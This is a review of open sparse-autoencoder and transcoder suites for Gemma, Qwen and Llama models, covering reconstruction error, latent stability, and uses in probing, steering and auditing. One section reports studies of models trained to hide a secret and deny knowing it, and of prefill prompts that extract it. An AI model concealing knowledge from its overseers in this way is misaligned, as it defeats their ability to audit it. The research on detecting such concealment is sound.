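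Alibaba's papers provide less evidence about how its open models relate to its closed ones. Deng and colleagues describe the models they studied as members of the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 series, and they mention no closed model in their account of the training. Alibaba sells its closed Qwen Max models under the same family name, which suggests common methods, but this is weaker evidence than Google's statement about Gemma and Gemini.

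Every dictionary in Gemma Scope 2 is for an open Gemma 3 model, but InfoQ's *Google Releases Gemma Scope 2 to Deepen Understanding of LLM Behavior* opens by calling the suite a set of tools for interpreting "Gemini 3 models" and mentions Gemma 3 only further down. Someone who read only the opening would think that Google had made a closed flagship open to inspection.

Google released Gemma 4 in April 2026, and *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes it. None of the suites in the table covers Gemma 4 or gpt-oss, the open-weight models that OpenAI released in 2025, though individual researchers may have published smaller sets of dictionaries for them. Researchers who want the coverage of Gemma Scope 2 have to work on Gemma 3, which is now also a generation behind Google's newest open models.

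## How accurately do the suites describe the open models themselves?

A circuit found in Gemma 3 can carry over to Gemini only if Gemma 3 actually has it. The dictionary used to find the circuit only approximates the model, and it comes from one training recipe and one random seed. Its labels usually come from another language model. Each of these can introduce errors, and several groups have measured how large those errors are.

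### Reconstruction error

McDougall and colleagues measured the fit of Gemma Scope 2 on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens each, and plotted FVU and delta loss against L0. The fit improves with more active latents and with a wider dictionary. FVU is about the same at all three sites, but delta loss is consistently higher for SAEs on the residual stream, probably because that stream carries everything that later layers read.

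*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reports how much variance two older suites leave unexplained at a middle layer. For MLP outputs in Gemma 2 2B, the Gemma Scope SAE left 30% unexplained and the transcoder 36%. The Llama Scope SAE for Llama 3.1 8B left 41%.

A cross-layer transcoder has to fit every layer at once. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained one at ByteDance on the base version of Qwen3 8B and released its weights. Their method pools the latents of all 36 layers and keeps the 360 strongest for each token. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) averaged 27% but varied a lot between layers. In a comparison version with exactly ten active latents per layer, FVU was roughly 5–12% in the first few layers and over 40% in layers 15 to 19. Letting those middle layers use more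 latents lowered their FVU by less than two percentage points. The transcoder therefore describes the middle layers less accurately than the average suggests.

Zhuo and colleagues also tried JumpReLU with the penalty from Gemma Scope 2. The number of active latents stalled at 452, above the target, while 41% of the latents died and FVU was 32%. They attribute the stall to the penalty weakening as the count nears the target, until the reconstruction error outweighs it. ByteDance chose its own settings for this run, so Google's cross-layer transcoders may fit better.

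In both training and testing, Zhuo and colleagues discarded tokens with extremely large activations. Almost all of these tokens were the first in a text. Such tokens can change what FVU measures.

### Massive activations

In many language models, a few entries of the activation take enormous values on a few tokens. Researchers call these massive activations and link them to attention sinks, which are tokens that receive attention largely regardless of the text. FVU squares every distance from the average, so these tokens can dominate it. If 99 activations lie at distance 1 from the average and one lies at distance 100, that one adds 10,000 to the sum of squares and the other 99 together add 99.

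Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, separate the two parts. They find the direction along which a model's activations vary most, the first principal component (PC1), and measure the error outside it, which they call content FVU. If w is the share of the variance that lies along PC1, then

total FVU = w × (FVU along PC1) + (1 − w) × (content FVU)

The SAEs they trained reproduce PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and total FVU is about (1 − w) times content FVU. In Qwen2.5 7B, where PC1 holds 99.9% of the variance, their SAEs leave 0.04% of the total variance unexplained but 33% of the content variance.

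They then measured released dictionaries on Wikipedia text. The table gives some of their results for SAEs on the residual stream near the middle of each model.

| Suite | Model and layer | Latents | L0 | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 16K | 42.0 | 0.245 | 0.305 |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 9B, layer 21 | 16K | 35.1 | 0.249 | 0.386 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 1B, layer 13 | 16K | 21.5 | 0.166 | 0.362 |
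| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 1B, layer 13 | 16K | 61.2 | 0.124 | 0.274 |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | 32K | 32.0 | 0.371 | 0.378 |

The sparser Gemma Scope 2 dictionary has less than half the total FVU of the Llama Scope one, but their content FVU is almost the same. The apparent advantage of Gemma Scope 2 comes mostly from PC1. The dictionaries describe different models, so neither column can be used to rank the training methods. The median ratio of content to total FVU was 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2, and between 1.02 and 1.05 for Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. Delisle and Tan tested Gemma Scope 2 only on the 1B model, so the ratio may differ for larger ones.

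The Qwen team trained Qwen-Scope without the extreme activations, and its SAEs fail on them. Across all tokens, a layer-7 SAE for Qwen3 8B had a total FVU of 1.02, slightly worse than always predicting the average. Removing the 0.8% of tokens with the largest activations lowered it to 0.24. At layer 18, including the extreme tokens lowered total FVU from 0.329 to 0.225 but raised content FVU from 0.34 to 20.8. The latents' readings on those tokens are best ignored.

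PC1 can also mislead researchers about which latents matter. Suppose an activation is (10, 0), with PC1 along the first axis. One latent with direction (1, 0) can reproduce it by firing at 10. Two latents with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) can also reproduce it by each firing at 6.25, because their second entries cancel. A TopK SAE's reconstruction loss doesn't favor the single latent as long as both solutions fit within the limit on active latents. Removing one latent of the pair changes the reconstruction to (5, 3.75) or (5, −3.75), which adds a component along the second axis that the activation didn't have. The model's predictions may then get much worse, which would make the latent look important.

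Delisle and Tan found this pattern in SAEs they trained on ten models. They ranked latents by how much removing each one hurt the model's predictions, then looked for counterparts in SAEs trained from other random seeds. In five of the models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 latents had no counterpart, compared with 19 to 27 of a random 50. In the Gemma 2 models, by contrast, 87% and 92% of the top 50 had counterparts. Leaving out latents that point even slightly along PC1 largely solves the problem for an SAE that has already been trained. This removed at most 4% of latents, and 77.5–96% of the new top 50 had counterparts.

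### What an interpretability score measures

To score a latent automatically, McDougall and colleagues show a language model some sequences on which the latent fires and some on which it doesn't, and ask for an explanation. They then give a model the explanation with a shuffled list of sequences and ask which ones make the latent fire. The score depends on how often the model is right. The width and sparsity of the dictionary make little difference to the score.

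Ye and colleagues used a similar procedure to compare dictionaries with the model's own neurons. A score of 1 means the explanations predict activity perfectly.

| Units scored | Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 0.782 | 0.817 |
| Transcoder latents | 0.790 | not tested |
| MLP neurons | 0.710 | 0.751 |
| MLP neurons, keeping the ten most active per token | 0.772 | 0.807 |
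| Neurons in randomly initialised MLP layers | 0.679 | 0.656 |

Much of the dictionaries' advantage over neurons disappears when the comparison includes only the most active neurons. The last row is more worrying, because a randomly initialised layer has learned nothing and still scores about two thirds. In Gemma 2 2B, the SAE scores only 0.10 higher than the random layer.

Heap and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on networks whose weights were all random and, according to Ye and colleagues, found that SAEs can still learn meaningful features. A likely reason is that the text itself has structure. A random network still turns two occurrences of the same word into similar activations, so an SAE can learn a latent for that word. A latent that fires on "the" is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned anything. A latent for a topic or sentiment that many different words can express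 is better evidence, because word identity alone would not produce it.

A small human test by Ye and colleagues supports this. One of the researchers judged 50 transcoder latents, 50 SAE latents and 50 neurons from Gemma 2 2B without knowing which were which. Transcoder latents were the easiest to interpret, with a clear pattern in 27, compared with 15 SAE latents and 14 neurons. But 16 of those 27 responded to surface patterns such as a particular word or punctuation mark. The number that responded to broader concepts was 11 for transcoders, 9 for SAEs and 8 for neurons, differences that are hard to distinguish from chance with one judge and samples this small.

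The score also depends on the judge. Delisle and Tan had one language model explain latents and another test the explanations, then swapped the models' roles. For the same 100 top-ranked latents of Pythia 1.4B, the average score was 0.551 in one arrangement and 0.669 in the other. Even a perfect score would only mean that the label predicts when the latent fires. Testing whether the model uses the latent's direction requires an intervention.

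### Neurons in disguise

If neurons are nearly as easy to interpret as latents, transcoders may partly have rediscovered them. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tested this by comparing weights. Gemma, Qwen and Llama models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two readings of its input x:

a = σ(g · x)(u · x)

The neuron's two input directions are g and u. When the neuron is strongly active, it responds roughly to the direction u + g if u · x is positive and to u − g if u · x is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units, one for each sign. They also keep only the strongest few dozen units per token, which makes the MLP sparse like a transcoder.

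They count a transcoder latent as a "neuron feature" if its encoder direction matches one of these input directions and its decoder direction matches the same neuron's output direction, each with a cosine similarity above 0.6 (0.7 in some analyses). Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two random directions in Gemma 3 4B, whose activations have 2,560 entries, would typically have a similarity of about ±0.02, so a match this close is very unlikely to be chance. In most of the transcoders, the matching latents also form a visibly separate cluster.

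The next table gives their counts about two thirds of the way through each model. The Gemma 3 transcoders come from Gemma Scope 2.

| Model | Latents in the transcoder | Neuron features, share of latents | Neuron features, share of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 262K | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 262K | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 262K | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 262K | 37.1% | 82.8% |
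| Qwen3 1.7B | 164K | 4.5% | 47.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 164K | 8.0% | 56.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 164K | 9.3% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 164K | 11.8% | 57.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32K | 39.4% | 64.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 131K | 16.2% | 59.2% |

The values in the last column are much higher than those in the one before it because neuron features fire more than ten times as often as other latents. The share of latents rises with model size partly because the larger Gemma models have more neurons while the transcoders keep the same width. In the 27B model, a layer has 21,504 neurons, or 43,008 units after splitting by sign, and about 97,000 latents match one of them, so many neurons must have several matching latents.

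Ye and colleagues had found much less overlap. In layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, 66% of transcoder latents had no neuron with a similar output direction, and only 3.2% matched one almost exactly. The two results are compatible because Ye and colleagues counted latents without weighting them by how often they fire, used a much stricter threshold for a match, and looked at the middle of the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski found few neuron features in early layers and many in late ones.

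Their next test measures which latents reproduce the MLP's computation. The MLP's Jacobian is the matrix that records how each entry of its output responds to a small change in each entry of its input. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was only about 0.3. The neuron features alone reached the same value. All the other latents together reached about 0.05, so in this test they contributed almost nothing to matching the MLP's response to small changes.

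This is a serious problem for circuits built from those latents, since a circuit is a claim about computation. But the test covers only small changes around a given input, whereas researchers often make large interventions. The study covers base models and mostly English text, and its main results concern single-layer transcoders. A preliminary look at two open cross-layer transcoders found that the more a latent writes to later layers, the less it resembles a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as a hint that the links across layers may not match the model's real computation. If they are right, the compact graphs that make cross-layer transcoders attractive would be less reliable than they look.

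Neurons cannot fully replace transcoder latents. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases. The best transcoder latent fired on the intended phrase for 75.6% of them, while neurons did so for almost none. Gemma 3 4B also used three neurons with mixed meanings to translate the Russian word for "red". Transcoder latents that combined two to four neurons isolated the colour more cleanly. The researchers remain unsure how far the model itself represents such features.

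How well transcoders replace the MLP overall depends on the measure. A version of the model that kept only its strongest neurons, with a small trained correction, had a much higher fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) than one built from transcoders, but its predictions stayed closer to the original model's. Evidently, some of what transcoders reconstruct has little effect on the output.

### Different seeds and widths

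SAE training starts from random weights, so two runs on the same data can learn different latents. Delisle and Tan report that Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that SAEs for Llama 3 8B shared just 30% of their latents when they differed only in their starting weights. In their own SAEs, Delisle and Tan count a latent as shared if the other run has a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7. By that measure, 44% to 68% of latents recurred, depending on the model. The share depends on the training method and the threshold, but in both studies a large fraction of latents did not recur.

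Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the comparison for transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, requiring both the encoder and decoder directions to match. In the dictionary with 32K latents, 9,800 recurred, compared with only 22,000, or about 2%, in the one with a million. Making the dictionary 32 times wider little more than doubled the number of recurring latents.

They conclude that most of the reliably learned, or stable, latents are neuron features. That holds at the narrower widths, where 7,600 of the 9,800 stable latents matched a neuron. At a million latents, slightly under half did (10,500 of 22,000). All of these transcoders used TopK, and the researchers acknowledge that JumpReLU transcoders, the kind in Gemma Scope 2, have a substantial number of stable latents that match no neuron.

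Many of the unstable latents may hardly have been trained. In the TopK transcoders, the encoder directions of latents that matched no neuron stayed close to their random starting values, with a median similarity of 0.48. In the one JumpReLU transcoder for which Shabalin and Piotrowski kept the starting weights, most of the active latents moved much further from their starting values.

Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), whose work Delisle and Tan summarise, are less pessimistic. They found that the subspaces spanned by groups of latents largely recur across runs, even though individual latents often don't. Two runs might learn different pairs of directions that span the same plane, as in the example of the cancelling latents. The latents that did recur also carried most of the signal that mattered for reconstruction and prediction.

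Leask and colleagues (2025) argued that SAEs do not find canonical units, a single correct list of basic features that every good dictionary would approach. Researchers had once hoped they would. Differences between SAEs of different widths also suggest that they do not. McDougall and colleagues treat it as established that SAEs completely miss some features that wider SAEs capture, and feature splitting adds to the differences.

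The scale of the coordinates also affects how well an SAE recovers features. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, built artificial data from known features and trained SAEs on rescaled versions that contained the same information. In one setting, removing the scaling raised the average similarity between learned and true features from 0.506 to 0.913. In another, where the features had been created in the scaled coordinates, removing it lowered the similarity from 0.836 to 0.482. In a real model the true features are unknown, so an experimenter can't tell in advance which coordinates are right.

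### Replies, and the claims that hold up

Google DeepMind addressed some of these faults in Gemma Scope 2, using Matryoshka training to reduce absorption. Ye and colleagues measured an average absorption score of 0.087 for an SAE from the first Gemma Scope, against almost zero for neurons. But less absorption does not make latents stable across seeds or rule out latents that reflect only the structure of the text.

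The extra seeds in the suite test stability more directly, but they cover only one combination of width and sparsity, so users of other versions must first find a similar latent in the version with extra seeds. Recurrence is a limited test, because a bias in the training method would appear in every copy. Delisle and Tan found that the top 50 latents recurred at rates of 95–100% in SAEs with an L1 penalty, including on models where the rate for TopK SAEs was 10% or less. Since the models were the same, it was the penalty that changed how consistently the SAEs divided up PC1.

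Interventions test more directly whether a suite describes the model. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18. Shabalin and Piotrowski found the matching latents in released transcoders. When they removed those latents' contributions, accuracy on addition fell from 94.3% to 30.6%. Among the latents that wrote to the relevant part of the output, only those matching the neurons had strong effects. In this case, the transcoders and the earlier neuron analysis identified the same mechanism, and disabling it impaired addition as expected.

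A drop in performance alone would be weaker evidence, since removing one of two latents that cancel each other out can also hurt performance. Delisle and Tan therefore used a test with a control. They changed five latents to make the model switch between "is" and "are", as it should when the subject of a sentence changes from singular to plural. The same procedure had to leave the verb unchanged when only another noun changed. In Gemma 2 2B, the procedure passed about 64% of the time. In GPT-2, Pythia 1.4B and Qwen2.5 7B, it never passed with the original ranking of latents, and after the correction for PC1 it passed 9%, 32% and 4% of the time, respectively. Passing does not mean that an SAE was the best tool, since a probe or a steering vector might have done as well.

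The most reliable claims name a property and its effect without depending on a particular latent. One example is "Gemma 2 2B represents whether the subject is plural at this layer, and changing that representation changes the verb," which researchers could confirm with another dictionary or with a method that uses none. Claims about circuits are more reliable when their steps are neurons that researchers can find in the model's weights, or latents that recur across seeds and pass a controlled intervention.

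Other claims, such as the number of features in a model, the exact inputs on which a latent fires, and the number of nodes in an attribution graph, can be taken to describe only the dictionary until someone shows that they also hold for the model. A ranking of the most important latents may largely reflect how one training run divided PC1. The absence of a latent is particularly weak evidence that the model lacks the corresponding feature, since a wider dictionary or one trained with another seed may well have a latent for it.

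## What have the open suites been useful for?

A latent may have no practical use even if it recurs across seeds and changes the output when researchers intervene on it. Someone who wants to detect a property in a model's activations can train a linear probe, a classifier that learns one weight per activation entry from labelled examples. Someone who wants to change the model's behaviour can finetune it, add a steering vector (a fixed direction) to its activations, or write a better prompt. These methods need little compute, so to be useful a dictionary has to outperform them or do something they can't. All of the unfavourable results below include that comparison, but several of the favourable ones don't.

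### Recognising known names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used Gemma Scope to study why a model sometimes admits that it doesn't know something and sometimes makes up an answer. They asked Gemma 2 2B and 9B for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the names in between. They then looked at the activation on the last token of each name and gave every latent a separation score:

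s = (share of unknown names on which it fires) − (share of known names on which it fires)

The same score with the sign reversed picks out latents for known names. To find general latents, they ranked each latent by its lowest score across the four types, so one that scored 0.85 on players but 0.40 on songs would count as 0.40.

In Gemma 2 2B, the top latent for known names fires on LeBron James and "12 Angry Men", while the top latent for unknown names fires on "Wilson Brown", a player who doesn't exist, and on the film title "20 Angry Men". The scores for how well latents separate known from unknown names rose through the early layers and levelled off around layer 9.

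The researchers found these latents in the base model and then tested them on the chat model, which Google had trained to decline some questions it can't answer. They asked it 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the unknown-name direction raised refusals to almost 100% for all four types, and adding the known-name direction lowered them slightly. In one example, the chat model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown but invented an answer when the researchers added the known-name direction.

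The added vectors were about twice as long as the activations themselves, which is a very large push. A second test is more convincing because it adds nothing. The researchers edited the model's weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-name direction d, by subtracting the part of each output that lies along it:

x′ = x − (x · d) d

In the two-dimensional example from the first section, removing the direction (0.6, 0.8) from (1.3, 1.6) leaves (0.064, −0.048). After the same kind of edit, the chat model refused much less often.

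Part of the mechanism involves certain attention heads in later layers, which normally carry facts from the name to the end of the question. Adding the unknown-name direction made these heads attend less to the name, even when the model knew the name.

Ferrando and colleagues found similar but weaker effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, so the strongest result comes from the smallest of the three models. Their main steering test compares the latents with random ones, which shows that the direction matters but not that finding it required an SAE. The difference between the average activations on unknown and known names might have worked as well.

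Researchers also looked for latents that predict which of the chat model's answers are wrong, excluding refusals. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. The best latent, from an SAE for the older Gemma 2B chat model, reached 0.732. On web text, it fires on statements that something is unknown, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation.

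### Eliciting a secret

A model may also contain information it has learned to withhold. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) describes models trained to give hints about a secret word without writing it. In the model whose word was "smile", one SAE latent for that word fired strongly on many of the hint tokens.

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a broader test with three kinds of secret. The researchers trained some versions of Gemma 2 9B to hide a word, and others to give advice suited to a user of one gender while denying that they knew the user's gender. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to follow an encoded instruction without revealing it. The auditor, a smaller model, had to guess the secret. The baseline was an auditor that saw only the prompt and the reply.

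For the SAE method, the auditor also received information about the latents with the highest values of

score = (average activation on the chosen tokens) × log(1 / share of all tokens on which the latent fires)

The second factor favours rare latents. With natural logarithms, a latent with an average activation of 5 scores 46 if it normally fires on one token in 10,000, but only 11.5 if it fires on one in ten.

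On ordinary prompts, the SAE information raised the auditor's success in most settings. The same kind of information from a model without the secret did not help, except with the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. Lists of likely words helped the auditor more than written descriptions of latents did. The logit lens can also produce such lists without an SAE, by reading off the words a middle layer would predict.

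The best methods used only the model's text, not its internals. When the researchers began the model's reply with "My secret is:" and let it continue, or had it write the user's side of the conversation, the auditor guessed the gender and the encoded instruction more than 90% of the time. The SAE method also beat the baseline on these two secrets, but by less. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret internally, which leaves little for an SAE to detect.

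The results in their previous draft had favoured the internal methods more. They had trained the Gemma models without unrelated conversations, which biased the activations towards the secret and made the hidden word unrealistically easy to read. They then added at least ten times as much unrelated chat data. A narrowly trained test model can therefore make a dictionary look better at auditing than it would be on an ordinary model.

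### Changing what a model learns

The Qwen team used its SAEs during training to prevent a chatbot from switching to the wrong language. For each language, *Qwen-Scope* selects latents that are more active on text in that language than on text in others. The encoder's value for the Chinese latent rose over the tokens just before an unwanted switch to Chinese, and subtracting the latent's direction made the switch less likely.

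To make the change permanent, the team added a term to the finetuning loss:

L_reduce = Σ_s ReLU(f_s(x) − α_s)

The sum is over the latents for the unwanted language. The term f_s(x) is the value the encoder computes for latent s before TopK selects the active latents, and α_s is the average of that value over text in the same language as the current text. If the Chinese latent averages −2 on English text, a value of −1.5 adds 0.5 to the loss and a value of −3 adds nothing.

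The table gives the percentage of responses with an unwanted switch after finetuning on 210,000 examples.

| Method | To Chinese, 1.7B | To Chinese, 8B | To Korean, 1.7B | To Korean, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary finetuning | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| With reinforcement learning | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| With a penalty that uses no SAE | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| With the SAE term | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

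This is one of the better cases for a dictionary because it beats real alternatives. For switches to Chinese, however, its lead almost disappears in the larger model. In a run with 110,000 examples, the 8B model also lost about two points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 1.3 and 1.4 points for the alternatives.

In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, Casademunt and colleagues (2025) intervene more forcefully by removing the directions of unwanted concepts from the activations during finetuning, with the same kind of projection as in the entity study. The model then has to learn the task without using those concepts. An SAE can supply the directions, but someone still has to decide which concepts are unwanted.

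Endless repetition required a different solution, because the latents that become more active when a Qwen model gets stuck in a loop also fire when it repeats a question on request. Suppressing them could therefore damage normal behaviour. The team first tried to steer the model towards better answers for reinforcement learning, but steering could not produce correct multi-step reasoning. They instead steered one answer in each group of samples into repetition, so that training could penalise a failure that would otherwise appear too rarely to learn from.

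Repetition fell to a very low level in all three models tested, which ranged from 1.7B to 30B parameters, while ordinary reinforcement learning reduced it only modestly. The effects on other skills were mixed. The 1.7B model's score on a multilingual maths test rose from 46.8 to 52.4, while the 8B model's score on following instructions fell from 71.0 to 69.0. Because the comparison was with ordinary reinforcement learning, the result supports adding repetitive examples but doesn't show whether an SAE is needed to make them.

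### Detecting toxic text and harmful intent

The Qwen team also built a toxicity detector from Qwen3 1.7B and 8B. For each of 13 languages, they took 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean texts and picked the latents whose firing rates differed most between the two sets. The detector flags a text as toxic if any chosen latent fires anywhere in it. In English, it reached an F1 score above 0.90 with both models. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of toxic texts the detector catches. Latents chosen on English text also worked fairly well in Russian and French, but much less well in Arabic, Chinese and Amharic.

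With a tenth of the labelled examples, the rule kept about 99% of its performance. It is easy to inspect because each alarm traces back to a particular latent and token. But the team reports no comparison with a classifier trained on the same labels. The headline scores also come from whichever layer did best on the test texts, though the team shows that a layer chosen in advance usually does nearly as well.

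In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of this kind, with a linear probe for comparison. The task was to detect harmful user requests from the activations of the Gemma 2 9B chat model. They expected a probe that used only a few latents to work better on new kinds of prompt, because it would rely on the central concepts and ignore accidental patterns.

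The 4,046 training examples included harmful requests and ordinary instructions. Some of the harmful requests contained jailbreaks, text meant to get a model to comply. Other requests only looked harmful, such as one asking how many words a dangerous request contains. The final test used 3,850 examples from different datasets, with two jailbreaks and two kinds of harmless but harmful-looking request that were kept out of training.

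The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on unfamiliar data. The best single latent could not fit the training set. With about 20 latents, the SAE probe fitted the training data and did well on familiar prompts, but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Other groups have found much the same. According to Smith and colleagues, Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with ordinary methods on many datasets and found that SAE probes rarely won, mainly when many labels were wrong and perhaps when there was little data. SAE probes did better on simple properties for which the dictionary had one clearly relevant latent. Apollo Research also found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception.

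Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting misuse of biology. They took each latent's highest activation in the prompt, which helps when the evidence is spread out. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this method could beat a probe on a single token, but did not consistently beat probes that use attention to combine the tokens.

### Why a dictionary can lose to a probe

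A linear probe learns its direction from labels for the exact property of interest. An SAE probe has to use directions that the SAE learned by reconstructing activations, without any information about the task.

Reconstruction can also lose the relevant information. For example, with the three-latent dictionary from the first section, the activations (1.3, 1.6) and (1.6, 1.375) both activate only latent 3, at 2.06, so a probe on the latents cannot distinguish them. A linear probe on the activations themselves, with the direction (0.8, −0.6), gives 0.08 for the first and 0.455 for the second.

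Smith and colleagues measured this loss by training linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions. With the original Gemma Scope SAE, this lowered performance by 0.0018 on familiar data but by 0.048 on unfamiliar data, where the researchers had hoped SAEs would help.

They offer several other explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, in which case even a perfect dictionary couldn't capture it with a few latents. Or the concepts may be simple, but the SAE learns them badly, for example because of feature absorption. A dictionary may also contain clean latents for misleading patterns, such as punctuation that happens to be more common in the harmful examples, and nothing prevents a sparse probe from using them. They suspect a mixture of causes. Better SAE training could fix some of these problems, but not a mismatch between the model's concepts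 and the category people want to detect.

### Steering Gemma 2

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other methods on 500 concepts at each of two layers in the Gemma 2 2B and 9B chat models. The concepts came from a public list of descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so each had a latent that was supposed to match it. A language model wrote most of the labelled examples, and each concept had 144 for training.

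In the detection test, each method had to recognise text containing the concept. In the steering test, it had to work the concept into answers to unrelated instructions. Another language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for use of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so an answer that scores 0 on any of them gets 0 overall. The table gives averages over both models.

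| Method | Uses labelled examples | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | No | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of finetuning | Yes | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | Yes | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | Yes | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | No | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | Yes | 0.917 | 0.157 |
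| Linear probe | Yes | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | Yes | 0.914 | not tested |

Using labelled examples to choose the latent made detection much better, which suggests that many of the published descriptions were poor. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that the descriptions tend to focus on particular words and miss more abstract properties. A classifier that only counted words did about as well as the best-chosen latents, so this part of the benchmark is a weak test of detecting subtle concepts.

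Better selection did not improve steering. The linear probe was likewise excellent at detection but steered worse than the SAE. The direction that best separates two groups of text is not necessarily one that later layers use to produce an answer.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that the benchmark was unfair to SAEs. By choosing and labelling latents differently, they brought SAE steering close to LoRA's performance. That is a large improvement, but LoRA was still well behind a simple prompt in the original results. Their method also relies on supervision, so it gives up part of the SAE's advantage of not needing labels.

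### Google DeepMind's change of priorities

Smith and colleagues gave more weight to the pattern across studies than to the harmful-intent result, which they did not consider enough on its own to change course. Other groups had reported negative results on probing, steering and making models forget dangerous knowledge, while most of the clear successes involved simple concepts or contrived tasks. Smith and colleagues argued that if SAEs were a major advance, it should not be so hard to find cases where they beat simpler methods.

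They decided to put less work into fundamental SAE research and more into other topics, such as comparing models before and after training and studying models that researchers have trained to deceive. They were also pessimistic about transcoders and crosscoders, and speculated that the field had invested too much in the whole approach.

Google DeepMind still released Gemma Scope 2 nine months later, hoping others would find it useful. Smith and colleagues had already argued more fully for keeping SAEs available. They expected SAEs to remain useful in some situations, especially for investigating puzzling behaviour, and wanted researchers to study their flaws and how to fix them.

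McDougall and colleagues also applied some of the March findings in the new suite. They started the chat SAEs from ones trained on pretraining text, as Smith and colleagues had recommended, and used their method for removing very frequent latents with little downside. They also used Matryoshka training, which Smith and colleagues had singled out as an encouraging advance.

### Finding things nobody was looking for

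Defenders of SAEs can reply that these comparisons don't test what SAEs are for. Training a probe requires labelled examples, so someone must already know what to look for. An SAE's dictionary of directions is learned without labels, so it might reveal a property that nobody had thought to label.

Most of the cases above do not test this reply. Researchers chose harmful intent, toxicity, unwanted Chinese and the AxBench concepts in advance. Even in the entity study, the researchers divided the names into known and unknown before searching for latents that matched. These results show that a dictionary can supply a useful direction for a concept researchers have already chosen.

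Secret elicitation comes closer, because the auditor did not know the answer, but it did know what kind of answer to look for, such as a single word or one of two genders. Text-only methods also did better. The Qwen team provides a small example in favour: it found that its repetition latents also fire on harmless repetition, and changed how it trained the model as a result.

The team's work on safety data is a partial test. They had a language model judge which latents of an SAE for Qwen3 8B were relevant to safety, based on the latents' descriptions, and then looked for relevant latents that no example in a sample of existing training data activated. They generated examples meant to activate these latents and checked that they did. Replacing 4,000 other synthetic safety examples with 4,000 of the targeted ones raised safety accuracy from 72.0% to 77.75%.

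The improvement came entirely from fewer refusals of harmless requests, which fell from 36% to 20.5%. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 20% to 24%. The dictionary revealed gaps that nobody had listed, but the experiment did not compare it with another method, such as asking a language model which topics were missing.

The clearest example comes from a Google DeepMind study that reported negative results on SAEs. Smith and colleagues looked for the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, and found that one of the strongest responded to question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before comparing the SAE with a linear probe. The cleanup also helped the linear probe, so the published scores understate what the SAE contributed. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar dataset flaws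 without an SAE, by reading the texts that a linear probe scored highest.

Using a dictionary to study data doesn't depend on transfer between models. Smith and colleagues point out that someone could use Gemma 2 and its SAEs to check a dataset before using it to train something based on a larger model. The Qwen team used latents to compare benchmarks. They found that 63% of the latents active on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, were also active on the harder MATH benchmark, while only 10% of those active on MATH were active on GSM8K. The developer of a closed model could use such results to choose training data or tests even if the model shared none of these latents.

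## Do different models contain the same features?

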